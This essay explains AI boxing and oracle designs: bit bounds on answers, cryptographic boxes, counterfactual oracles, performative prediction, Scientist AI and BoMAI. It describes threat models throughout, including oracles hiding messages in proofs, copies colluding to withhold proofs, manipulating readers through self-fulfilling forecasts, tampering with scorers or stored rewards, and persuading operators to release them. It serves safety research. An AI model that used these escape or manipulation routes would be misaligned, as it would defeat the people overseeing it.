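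Even one in a billion is a judgement, since nobody can run billions of trials. But when the answer is short, people can write down beforehand what they would do in response to each possible answer, and work out how likely each action is to go wrong. The value of q depends heavily on those plans. If they would build a reactor whenever the answer was "safe", they would build an unsafe design half the time even if a coin flip chose the answer.

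The bound also assumes that this answer is the AI's only channel for doing harm. Refusing to answer counts as one more possible answer, and the box has to release every answer at a fixed time.

### Why the bits add up

Three ten-bit answers have 2<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, the same number as one thirty-bit answer, even if people choose each question based on the previous answers. If q is one in a billion for a whole series of random answers, the bound guarantees nothing after thirty yes-or-no questions. Armstrong noted in his paper on oracles that longer answers may mean fewer follow-up questions, but the bound depends only on the total number of bits.

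Adding up the risks of separate answers, instead of their bits, can understate the danger. If each ten-bit answer has at most a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, three of them have at most a three in a million chance, provided that each disaster comes from a single answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains why it might not. In its example, people believe that any message of up to five bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is harmless alone, but the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message.

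Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. This works only if people can tell whether half an answer is right. They also want each oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer, because an oracle that planned further ahead could spread a dangerous message over many harmless answers.

Counting bits can also make harmless uses look dangerous. *A BOXED AI* compares 14,000 words of free text, which might persuade someone to release an AI, with 140,000 forecasts of "rain" or "no rain", which could not. The forecasts total 140,000 bits, so the bound guarantees nothing, but people who use them only to decide whether to carry an umbrella are probably safe.

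### Choosing from a list

A narrow channel is more useful when the AI chooses from a list of answers written by people. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask a restricted oracle, and gave the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The choice carries about twenty bits, less than three characters of text, but it can identify a detailed research project that the AI did not help write.

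To score the choice, people would fund the AI's pick and another project chosen at random. After a year they would judge which had done better, and reward the AI if its pick had won. They would never have to explain to the AI what makes a project good. But an AI that could predict their judgement might pick a project that merely impressed them.

Checking the list doesn't remove all the danger. Suppose people vet twenty projects and find that each has at most a one in a thousand chance of hiding a disastrous flaw. If the AI knows which ones are flawed, it can pick a flawed one whenever the list contains one, so the risk could be as high as 2 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as before, with twenty answers instead of 2<sup>n</sup>.

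An answer can also make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. If investors hear the answer and buy those shares, the price rises, and the AI earns its reward by causing the outcome. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. One way to avoid this is to score the AI only on answers that nobody reads.

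### Questions with one right answer

Another way to take away the AI's choice is to ask a question with only one correct answer, which a simple program can check. For example, finding the prime factors of a 600-digit number may be far beyond human ability, but a program can quickly check that the factors are prime and multiply to the right number. If the program also requires them to be in increasing order, only one answer can get through. That answer is about 2,000 bits long, but the AI can only choose whether to give it. The bound depends on how many different answers can get out, not on how long they are.

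Proofs are harder to restrict, because every provable theorem has many valid proofs. The AI could hide one bit in each choice between two valid versions, such as whether to swap two steps or add an unnecessary one. A proof with 256 of these choices could carry a message as long as the one that worried Terrisse, and a verifier would still accept it.

In principle, people could list all possible proofs from shortest to longest, with ties broken alphabetically, and ask for the first valid one, so that only one answer would be correct. A program can check that a proof is valid by reading it once and testing each step, but to check that it is the first, the program would also have to rule out every earlier candidate. A proof only 100 bits long has about 10<sup>30</sup> shorter candidates, and interesting proofs are much longer. The AI could try to prove that no earlier candidate is valid, but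 that second proof would probably be far too long to check.

Paul Christiano, then a cryptographer and later a prominent AI safety researcher, tried to get around this with rewards in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). In his scheme, a filter gives each copy of the AI ten minutes to produce a proof of a certain length, then reports only whether it succeeded. Once people know the length, they ask fresh copies whether there is a proof of that length starting with 0, then with 00 or 01, and so on until they have the whole proof. A copy is rewarded if it produces a suitable proof and punished if it doesn't.

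This takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano also described a method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. Roughly forty questions are enough to find the right length, since each can halve the range. The filter then adds random conditions that each rule out about half the remaining proofs, and another forty questions are enough to find how many conditions leave just one proof. The filter lets a whole proof through only after both searches are done.

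The flaw is that a copy can't fake a proof but can hide one it has found. If the copies withheld every harmless proof, the first one released could contain a hidden message. The commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out this incentive to lie. Christiano answered that each copy would care more about its own reward than about helping the others, but Yudkowsky thought the copies could coordinate by predicting one another, without communicating. Christiano later added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all."

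It's safer to ask questions guaranteed to have only one correct answer, such as what a number's prime factors are, than to ask questions with many correct answers and rely on the AI to report the first.

### A box made of encryption

All of this assumes that the AI's hardware leaks nothing. Christiano proposed a way to get close to that in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

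A toy version works with single digits. You encrypt a digit by adding a secret random digit to it and keeping only the last digit of the sum. With the secret digits 4 and 9, the numbers 3 and 5 become 7 and 4. A computer given only the encrypted digits adds them, gets 11 and keeps 1. Someone who knows the secret digits adds those too, gets 13 and keeps 3. Subtracting 3 from 1 gives −2, and adding 10 to get back to a single digit gives 8, which is 3 + 5. The computer did the addition without receiving any information about the original numbers.

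A full scheme also allows multiplication, and any program can be broken down into additions and multiplications of bits. The computer scientist Craig Gentry had recently found such a scheme. People could therefore encrypt an entire AI along with its data and run it on a computer that never has the key.

The AI couldn't observe its surroundings, because its only inputs would be the data that people had encrypted for it. It couldn't send signals to them either, because the computer would carry out the same sequence of operations whatever the AI was thinking, and the numbers in its circuits would look random to anyone without the key. One reader suggested that the AI could pause its computation to signal in something like Morse code. Christiano replied that an encrypted program has no way to pause.

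He argues by contradiction that the box is secure. If the AI could detectably affect the outside world, an observer could use that effect to tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program of the same length, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the AI can have no such effect. This guarantee is close to noninterference, but it rules out only effects that somebody could detect with a feasible amount of computation.

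To get an answer out, people would delete the AI, then run a checking program on its encrypted output. They would decrypt one bit showing whether the answer had passed, and decrypt the answer only if it had. Christiano first imagined asking for the design of a friendly AI, one whose goals are reliably good for people, and using a checker that could recognise such a design.

### Who has to be trusted?

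Someone has to hold the key and act as gatekeeper. The AI can't speak to this person, which removes most of the danger Yudkowsky wrote about, but one reader worried that the gatekeeper might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano hoped to destroy the key and replace it with one that could decrypt only approved answers. He thought this was probably impossible with ordinary computers but might be possible with quantum ones.

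The computer that uses the key also has to be isolated. Terrisse describes a wartime encryption machine, the 131-B2, whose cipher was unbreakable in theory. A Bell Labs researcher found by chance that an instrument across the room was picking up the message from the machine's radio emissions. In Christiano's box, the AI runs on a separate computer, so the one that uses the key can at least be small and simple.

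The encryption assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any computer to solve. Nobody has proved this, and AI is getting better at attacking such assumptions. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who hopes that AI will eventually give people more confidence in the problems that survive. If these lattice problems turned out to be easy, Christiano's proof would fail, but the AI wouldn't automatically be able to escape. It would still need to know what its own encrypted form looked like, and it has no access to that information inside the box.

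In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky said he thought it very unlikely that people could verify a friendly AI handed to them by a hostile superintelligence but not build one themselves. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. Both could be right, since proof checkers already exist but a definition of friendliness does not. Christiano agreed that the friendliness test was the weak point, and added a note that the box could instead be used for problems with a unique, checkable answer. Years later he wrote that the cryptography still seemed fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea.

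### What the encryption costs

In 2010 Christiano guessed that an encrypted program would run a couple of billion times slower than an ordinary one, even on dedicated hardware, and hoped that researchers could reduce this to about 100 times. Part of the slowdown is unavoidable, because the encryption hides which branch of the program to follow, so the computer has to work through all of them.

*FHE can't save us* (2024) puts the slowdown at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. A minute of computation would then take between 17 hours and almost two years, compared with nearly 4,000 years at Christiano's original estimate. The newer range is rough, since the same article says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, a slowdown of billions. Even at 1,000 times, a three-month training run would last 250 years. Training the AI in the ordinary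 way and encrypting it afterwards would be more realistic, but then the box would offer no protection during training.

*A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) suggests splitting the AI among three computers instead. The scheme hides a number by choosing a random straight line whose height at zero is that number, then giving each computer the line's height at a different point. One point is compatible with every possible number, but any two determine the line and therefore the number. The computers can add and multiply hidden numbers without revealing them, and the secrecy doesn't depend on any computational problem being hard to solve.

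Terrisse ran a simple simulated world, Conway's Game of Life, only about three times slower this way. But the demonstration ran all three parts on the same machine. Terrisse recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometre apart, because two of them leaking together would reveal everything. The computers must exchange messages to do multiplications, and a signal takes more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, thousands of times longer than a basic processor step. Doing many multiplications at once would reduce the delay, so it is hard to guess how much a large AI would slow down.

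### When the right answer is dangerous

Taking away the AI's choice doesn't make the answer safe. Some widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to factor a certain large number. If someone asks an oracle to factor it, the only correct answer would let them read other people's messages, even if the oracle isn't hostile. Similarly, Christiano noted that a cure for cancer chosen without any malice could still be a disaster if most cures were deadly.

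The bound covers these cases, because q includes every disaster an answer might cause, whether by deception, persuasion or a dangerous truth. But it helps only when q is small. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice wants to ask which of two policies would get the world safely past advanced AI. If people will follow the answer and the wrong policy is fatal, choosing by coin flip has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The bound for a one-bit answer is twice that, or 100 per cent, so even an answer this short comes with no guarantee of safety.

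People should therefore ask an untrusted oracle only questions that they would be willing to settle at random. They might let it choose among a million carefully vetted research projects, since a bad choice would mostly waste money, but they should not let it choose how to survive the arrival of superintelligence. This partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that safe oracles tend not to be useful in the way he cares about, though such an oracle could still answer many questions that are worth money or lives.

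The bound doesn't cover harm the AI can do without giving an answer. One reader of Christiano's post worried that an AI could create humanlike minds inside the box and make them suffer, or count on its keepers being unwilling to delete them. The bound also doesn't limit what happens if people later give the AI a wider channel. After an oracle has harmlessly forecast the rain correctly for years, its owners may want to ask it about something more important.

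## Can an oracle be built with no reason to manipulate its readers?

A short list of permitted answers limits how much an oracle can influence its readers, whatever its goals are. Another approach is to allow long answers but reward the oracle in a way that gives it nothing to gain from influencing anyone. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could still gain from influencing people, because it can make its answers more accurate by changing the world to match them.

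### Predictions that make themselves true

Researchers call a forecast performative if announcing it changes the outcome it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a prediction of the fastest driving route, which becomes wrong if so many drivers take that route that it gets congested. A forecast can also come true because people act on it, as when investors buy a share after hearing a tip that its price will rise.

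Suppose an oracle has to forecast next month's price of a share, and its penalty is the square of its error. If nobody reads the forecast, the best guess is 100, which is typically off by 10, so the average penalty is 100. Suppose also that announcing 100 would not affect the price, but announcing 0 would start a panic that bankrupts the company and drives the price to exactly 0. Announcing 0 would then carry no penalty, so an oracle designed only for accuracy should announce 0.

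The oracle in this example need not dislike people or want to leave its box. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes write that the same incentive could lead a much more powerful oracle to bring about a world in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence. Life is chaotic, so such worlds may be the most predictable.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

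Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual oracle", which gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. Each time the oracle answers, a random device determines whether the answer is erased. Usually it isn't, and the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. Perhaps one time in a hundred, an erasure event E occurs. An automatic system then hides the answer from everyone, later compares it with what happened, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

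In symbols, let F be the quantity people are asking about, o the oracle's answer, and S(F, o) the score for accuracy. Let I be 1 if E occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

and the average reward the oracle can expect from giving the answer o is

expected R = P(E) × (expected S(F, o), given E)

The effect on readers has dropped out:

1. If E doesn't occur, I is 0, so every answer earns 0, including one that starts a panic.
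2. If E occurs, nobody reads o, so o cannot change F.
3. The random device fixes P(E), so o cannot change that either.

The oracle can then improve its expected score only by making its answer fit a world in which nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the penalty is squared error, for example, the oracle does best by reporting the average value it expects F to have if E occurs.

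In the share example, the two forecasts have these average penalties:

| Forecast | If people read it | If nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 10,100 |

An ordinary oracle gets the penalties in the middle column, so it announces 0. A counterfactual oracle gets only those in the last column, where a forecast of 0 misses by about 100, so it announces 100. The best answer is the same for any probability of erasure above zero.

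This answers part of Yudkowsky's case against boxes. His gatekeeper faces an AI that gains by persuading someone, while a counterfactual oracle that cares only about this reward gains nothing from persuasion. The proof holds however capable the oracle is and however easily its readers are swayed, but it assumes that the reward works as described and that the oracle cares about nothing else.

### When it matters that people read the answer

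A counterfactual oracle tells people what would have happened if they hadn't read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what each company would make if nobody read the prediction. But if a company would have made 25, the network would announce 25, and the company would make 32.5 once people had read that. More training couldn't fix this, because the network was already giving the right answer to the question it had been trained on.

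Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because anyone who reads the answer knows that premise is false. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. A forecast that ignores these effects is of limited use to her.

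For warnings, though, the right question is what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. If the oracle says that a dam will fail next spring, engineers can repair it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would have a reason not to mention the dam, or to describe the danger in a way that led nobody to fix it.

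If the device erases one in a hundred of the oracle's warnings, one in a hundred of the dam failures it predicts will come without warning. The 2021 paper proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world the AI uses for planning, so people can read every answer. But the AI then has to work out what would happen in a world where nobody reads its answer, without ever getting feedback from such a world.

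For some questions, people also have to find out the truth themselves even when nobody reads the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. If E occurs, somebody still has to test the treatment so that the automatic system has a result to compare with the oracle's answer.

The two worlds can differ greatly when the stakes are high. Suppose people ask for the text of the best AI safety paper published in the next ten years. In the unread world, a hostile AI might take over before then and write the paper itself. An accurate oracle would then give people that AI's text, even though the oracle had no goal of harming them. This danger is speculative, because the hostile AI would need a motive to influence a world other than its own. But it is a good reason to ask about next month's prices instead of the next decade's research.

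### Tampering and cooperation

The proof assumes that the oracle can't affect the random device or the scoring system, but the oracle may have a reason to try. If the score is minus the squared error, the oracle in the share example expects −100 when E occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so it would prefer E never to occur. Adding 1,000 points to every score reverses this preference, because the oracle then expects 900 when E occurs. It is indifferent only if the bonus equals its expected penalty, which people don't know in advance.

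Participants in the discussion thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* worried more about the scoring system. One asked how anyone could make an automatic system secure against a superintelligence, especially when people have promised not to look at what the oracle sends to that system. Another replied that the system could record the true outcome first, without looking at the answer, and then calculate the distance between the two numbers. That seems a good reply when the oracle is predicting a share price. A program that subtracts one number from another is far smaller than the seL4 kernel, so people could plausibly prove that no answer can corrupt it. A program that had to grade an essay would be much harder to protect.

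Erasing one answer also may not remove the forecast from the world. If people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle has to predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again. Rubi and Johannes doubt that the people running an oracle would obey, since they would want an answer to every important question and could rephrase a question to get around the rule.

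Competing companies could recreate the problem. Suppose two of them have counterfactual oracles that both forecast the same company's share price. If the second oracle forecasts 0 and starts a panic, then 0 is also the accurate answer for the first, even when nobody reads it, and vice versa. Each oracle correctly predicts a world without its own answer, but together they bankrupt the company. A single random draw that erased both answers at once would prevent this, but the competitors would have to agree to share it and to include every other influential forecaster.

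An oracle might also cooperate with its own later copies. One participant in the thread noted that if its goals include those copies' scores, it has a reason to escape and help them, even though escaping earns it nothing now. The design therefore needs a myopic oracle, which maximizes only its reward in the current episode, the limited period of interaction over which that reward is added up.

### What would training produce?

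Training pushes a system towards answers that score well, but it doesn't guarantee that the system ends up with high scores as its goal. Christiano's version of the idea, which he calls counterfactual oversight, offers some protection. As in Armstrong's spot checks, people choose which cases to check at random after the system has acted, so it can't behave well only in those cases. But the method is again weak against a system that needs to misbehave only once.

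Learning only from erased answers is also slow. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, a thousand training examples take about 100,000 questions. Training the oracle on historical records first would be faster, but Rubi and Johannes point out that those records contain no case in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. An oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would therefore fit the records equally well, and nobody could tell them apart by their training scores. Rubi and Johannes would like the kind that ignores its influence, but say that nobody knows how to make training more likely to produce it.

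### Can a better score make public forecasts honest?

Erasure would be unnecessary if some scoring rule rewarded honesty even when people read the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether such a rule exists. In its model, an expert who knows the function f announces a probability p for an event, which then has probability f(p). An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p, so it is still right after people have heard it.

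Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and when it publishes a forecast of p, the real probability of a run becomes f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Every extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point to the real risk, because some readers withdraw their money. The only honest forecast is 60 per cent, since no other forecast matches the risk it produces. Its average squared error is 0.24, because the AI misses by 0.4 six times in ten and by 0.6 the rest of the time. If the AI announces 100 per cent instead, the real risk rises to 80 per cent, but the average squared error falls to 0.20. The AI therefore scores better by falsely declaring a run certain, which makes a run more likely.

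The main theorem shows that this is the normal case. For any sufficiently smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best possible score.

The reason is easiest to see with squared error. When the event has probability q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

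At an honest forecast, p = q, and a tiny change in p alone makes almost no difference to the penalty, because p = q already minimizes the penalty for a fixed q. But changing p also changes q, at the rate f′(p), which changes the penalty at the rate f′(p) × (1 − 2p). That is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if p is one half. Otherwise, the AI can lower its penalty by moving p slightly up or down. Erasure avoids this problem by making f constant, so f′(p) is zero everywhere.

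Oesterheld and colleagues also worked out how large the error can get. For a two-outcome forecast scored by squared error, the gap between p and f(p) is at most half the rate at which the forecast moves the outcome. In the bank example that limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20. In their simulations of forecasts with five outcomes, substantial errors were common.

For two outcomes, they proved that anyone who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Such a rule is impractical because it must penalize the same mistake exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

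Even a perfectly honest oracle can be left with a dangerous choice. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each prove accurate once announced. The 10 and 90 per cent forecasts score equally well on squared error, but they lead to very different outcomes for the bank's customers. An oracle with even a slight preference for something besides accuracy could choose between them on that basis.

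One way to remove the oracle's preference is to have it forecast repeatedly, each time predicting what will happen given its previous forecast. In the simpler bank example, a first forecast of 0 leads to 30 per cent, then 45, then 52.5, and eventually 60. In the example with three honest forecasts, the process leads to 10 per cent if it starts below 60 and to 90 if it starts above, so the bank's fate depends on the starting forecast rather than on the oracle's choice.

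*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has predictors forecast what would happen under each of several possible actions, and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose an action. The predictors compete in a zero-sum game, in which one predictor's gain is another's loss. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action makes forecasting easier for all the predictors, so none gains an advantage from it.

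Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead of choosing a number. In his start-up example, forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each come true if announced, and the chance of success is 40 per cent if the oracle declines to answer. Under mild conditions, his rule gives the range between the no-answer value and the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach by repeated guessing, which here is 10 to 40 per cent. He also offers a rule that covers all three self-fulfilling forecasts and gives 10 to 90 per cent. The oracle has no choice under either rule, but the designers have to pick one, and a range of 10 to 90 per cent is of little use to a founder.

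### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and few ways to act. LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded, has since worked on turning the proposal into a formal argument.

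*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose core, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, another process relabels the data. It records a sentence from a web page as something a certain person wrote on a certain date, rather than as a fact. The Predictor then has to explain why people write what they do, and the truth of their claims is one possible explanation. This is meant to let it learn from text full of ambition and deceit without imitating either. The paper lists requirements for this relabelling but doesn't give a finished method.

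Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it may not favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of past data. Developers may not reward it for pleasing users, or choose between versions by how well they forecast after release, since a version might forecast well by causing the panics it predicts. This would rule out much of the training companies now use for chatbots, including rewards based on human approval.

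Unlike a counterfactual oracle's answers, the Predictor's answers take into account what happens when people read them. People can ask it how likely a bank run is if they announce a 10 per cent chance, and how likely it is if they announce 90. A separate program, the Scaffold, looks for announcements that would still be accurate once people had read them. It may still have to choose between one that leads to calm and one that leads to panic, but it does so by rules that people write and can inspect, such as preferring the announcement with less risk of harm. A guardrail also withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's estimate, would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

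### How much does the new theorem prove?

Training involves chance, so it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the specified harm above a chosen limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. They prove that at every stage of training

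probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The bound holds because, in each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C times what it was before, and so at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed C × R either. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require the Predictor to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>.

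They offer this number only as an illustration, and the independence it assumes is doubtful. A single bad habit, such as underestimating harm whenever a message sounds kind, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The relevant probability is then the chance that the network acquires the habit, which might not be small. Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound covers coordinated mistakes from any source, including a hidden goal inside the network. That is true, but only because such cases would make C or R larger, and they acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. R is especially hard to measure because it describes networks before training, and hardly any random network makes good predictions.

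The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harm, so it doesn't select for dangerous Predictors. This removes the incentive in the share example. But Rubi and Johannes's point about historical records still applies, because a training process that never rewards manipulation may never penalise it either. The theorem doesn't show which kind of Predictor training would favour.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance also allows some steering. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a position that moves left or right at random, with odds that depend partly on the announced forecast. By symmetry, a Predictor that satisfies the definition must treat 5 and −5 the same way, so it can't push the position towards 5 from both sides. It can still push the position towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

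LawZero describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The result doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, mistakes caused by too little data, or agents built around the Predictor. LawZero is now working on such agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The agent may have goals of its own and learn which proposals get approved, so it could have a reason to mislead even an honest Predictor.

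## Can a box remove the wish to leave it?

The designers of Scientist AI want it to have no goals. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which does have a goal but runs inside a box that makes leaving useless for achieving that goal.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, and a human operator is locked in with it. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator is in the room and the door has locked again. BoMAI is myopic, meaning it gives no weight to rewards in later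 episodes.

### Why leaving does not pay

Suppose an episode has ten steps, and honest work earns BoMAI 0.8 per step, or 8 per episode. BoMAI could instead do the same work for seven steps while persuading the operator to rig its future rewards. The operator then opens the door, so the last three steps earn nothing and the episode is worth 5.6. Once outside, the operator rigs the system to give BoMAI the maximum reward of 10 in every later episode.

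| Plan | Reward in this episode | Reward over 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 8 | 800 |
| Scheme | 5.6 | 5.6 + 99 × 10 = 995.6 |

An AI that cared about all 100 episodes would choose the scheme, but a myopic AI compares 8 with 5.6 and so keeps working. A larger reward in later episodes would not change its choice.

The room and the myopia depend on each other. If the room had an internet connection, even a myopic AI might use the second step to pay somebody to break in and enter full marks for the other eight. If the AI cared about later episodes, the sealed room would only delay its reward for escaping.

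In Yudkowsky's games, the AI player won if the gatekeeper opened the box. BoMAI's operator may open the door at any time, and BoMAI may be persuasive enough to make that happen, but it would lose reward by doing so. Cohen and colleagues can therefore accept that humans are not secure. They still have to worry about channels nobody listed, because BoMAI could use the outside world through one before the episode ended.

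Their design for the room has to stop signals from the operator as well as from the computer. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up. The operator types by blocking laser beams. Cohen and colleagues considered whether the operator could also signal by blocking neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years. The hardest part is the solid support holding up the glass box, because sound can travel through it. They suggest cancelling the sound and masking what remains with noise, but leave the engineering to others.

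### How BoMAI learns

BoMAI chooses its actions using a world-model that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action. As in Solomonoff induction, it begins with infinitely many models, each with a weight. After every step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model had assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose there were only two models, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first gave the operator's latest reply a probability of 10 per cent, and the second gave it 60 per cent. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.08 and 0.12. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so the second model is now more probable. At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the most probable model and chooses the plan that this model predicts will earn the most reward before the episode ends.

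An AI that always follows its current best plan may never discover a better one, so it also has to explore. In a forum post about an early draft, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), Cohen explained why he did not let the AI explore by itself. The automatic methods he had considered were so curious that the AI would have to try killing everyone in case that was "a weird cheat code". Instead, a human mentor, who is not the operator, sometimes chooses all of BoMAI's actions for an episode. The probability of this is

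P(mentor takes over) = min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a fixed positive number. The information gain measures how much BoMAI expects a mentored episode to change its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor behaves.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor takes over from BoMAI less and less often. If the mentor takes over an episode with probability p, the expected information from a mentored episode must be at least p/η. Because the mentor takes over only with probability p, the expected information from the episode overall is at least p²/η. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the sum of p² over all episodes has a finite expected value. If that value were 50, p could be 10 per cent or more in at most 5,000 episodes on average, because each of those episodes adds at least 0.01 to the sum.

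Their next theorem is that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They first show that BoMAI's predictions become accurate, both for its own plans and for the mentor's behaviour. BoMAI chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, and acting like the mentor is one of its options, so the predicted reward of its chosen plan is at least as high as the mentor's. Since both predictions approach the truth, its actual expected reward is eventually at least as high too.

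Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. They expect BoMAI to become vastly superhuman, because people probably learn only a fraction of what they could from their observations. *That Alien Message* is based on the same idea. But they prove only that BoMAI will match the mentor at earning reward. If the operator gives high rewards for bad answers, BoMAI can satisfy the theorem by giving them.

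The theorem also assumes that one of BoMAI's world-models is exactly true. To make this likely, Cohen and colleagues include every model that a computer program can express. This makes BoMAI impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. It would also have far too many possible plans to search. Even if BoMAI could send only ten characters per step, chosen from 26 letters and a space, a ten-step episode would have about 10<sup>143</sup> possible sequences of messages. Cohen and colleagues hope researchers can carry the safety features over to practical systems, much as simple but impractical methods for playing perfect chess led to usable ones.

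### A reward that somebody could change later

Cohen and colleagues drew a diagram to show that BoMAI has no reason to influence the outside world, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it can affect. BoMAI's actions can affect the operator and the current reward, but they can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves. By then, the rewards for that episode seem to be fixed.

But the rewards, they write, are really "set in silicon", meaning that the computer stores them in memory, which somebody could alter later. One world-model might predict the reward the operator enters, while another predicts the reward the memory will contain a year from now. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen, so the evidence cannot favour either.

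The two models can still lead to different plans. In the example, the scheme earns 5.6 when counted by the rewards the operator enters. But suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to go outside and change the stored total to 10. Under the second model, the scheme would then earn 10 in the current episode and honest work would earn 8, so a perfectly myopic AI that believed this model would choose the scheme.

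Cohen said on the forum that it had taken him months to notice this kind of model. The diagram was correct about the real world, but an AI acts on its own model of the world, which may be wrong about things it has never tried. The same problem affects any safety argument based only on what would in fact benefit an AI.

### A penalty on memory

Since the evidence can't rule out the model in which tampering pays, Cohen and colleagues give it a low starting weight. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine with two working tapes. One tape has ℓ cells, which the machine can use at any time. The other is endless, but the machine can move along it only between episodes, when it can't output any rewards. The starting weight is proportional to

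β<sup>ℓ</sup>

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Every extra cell of memory that a model needs during an episode therefore multiplies its weight by β.

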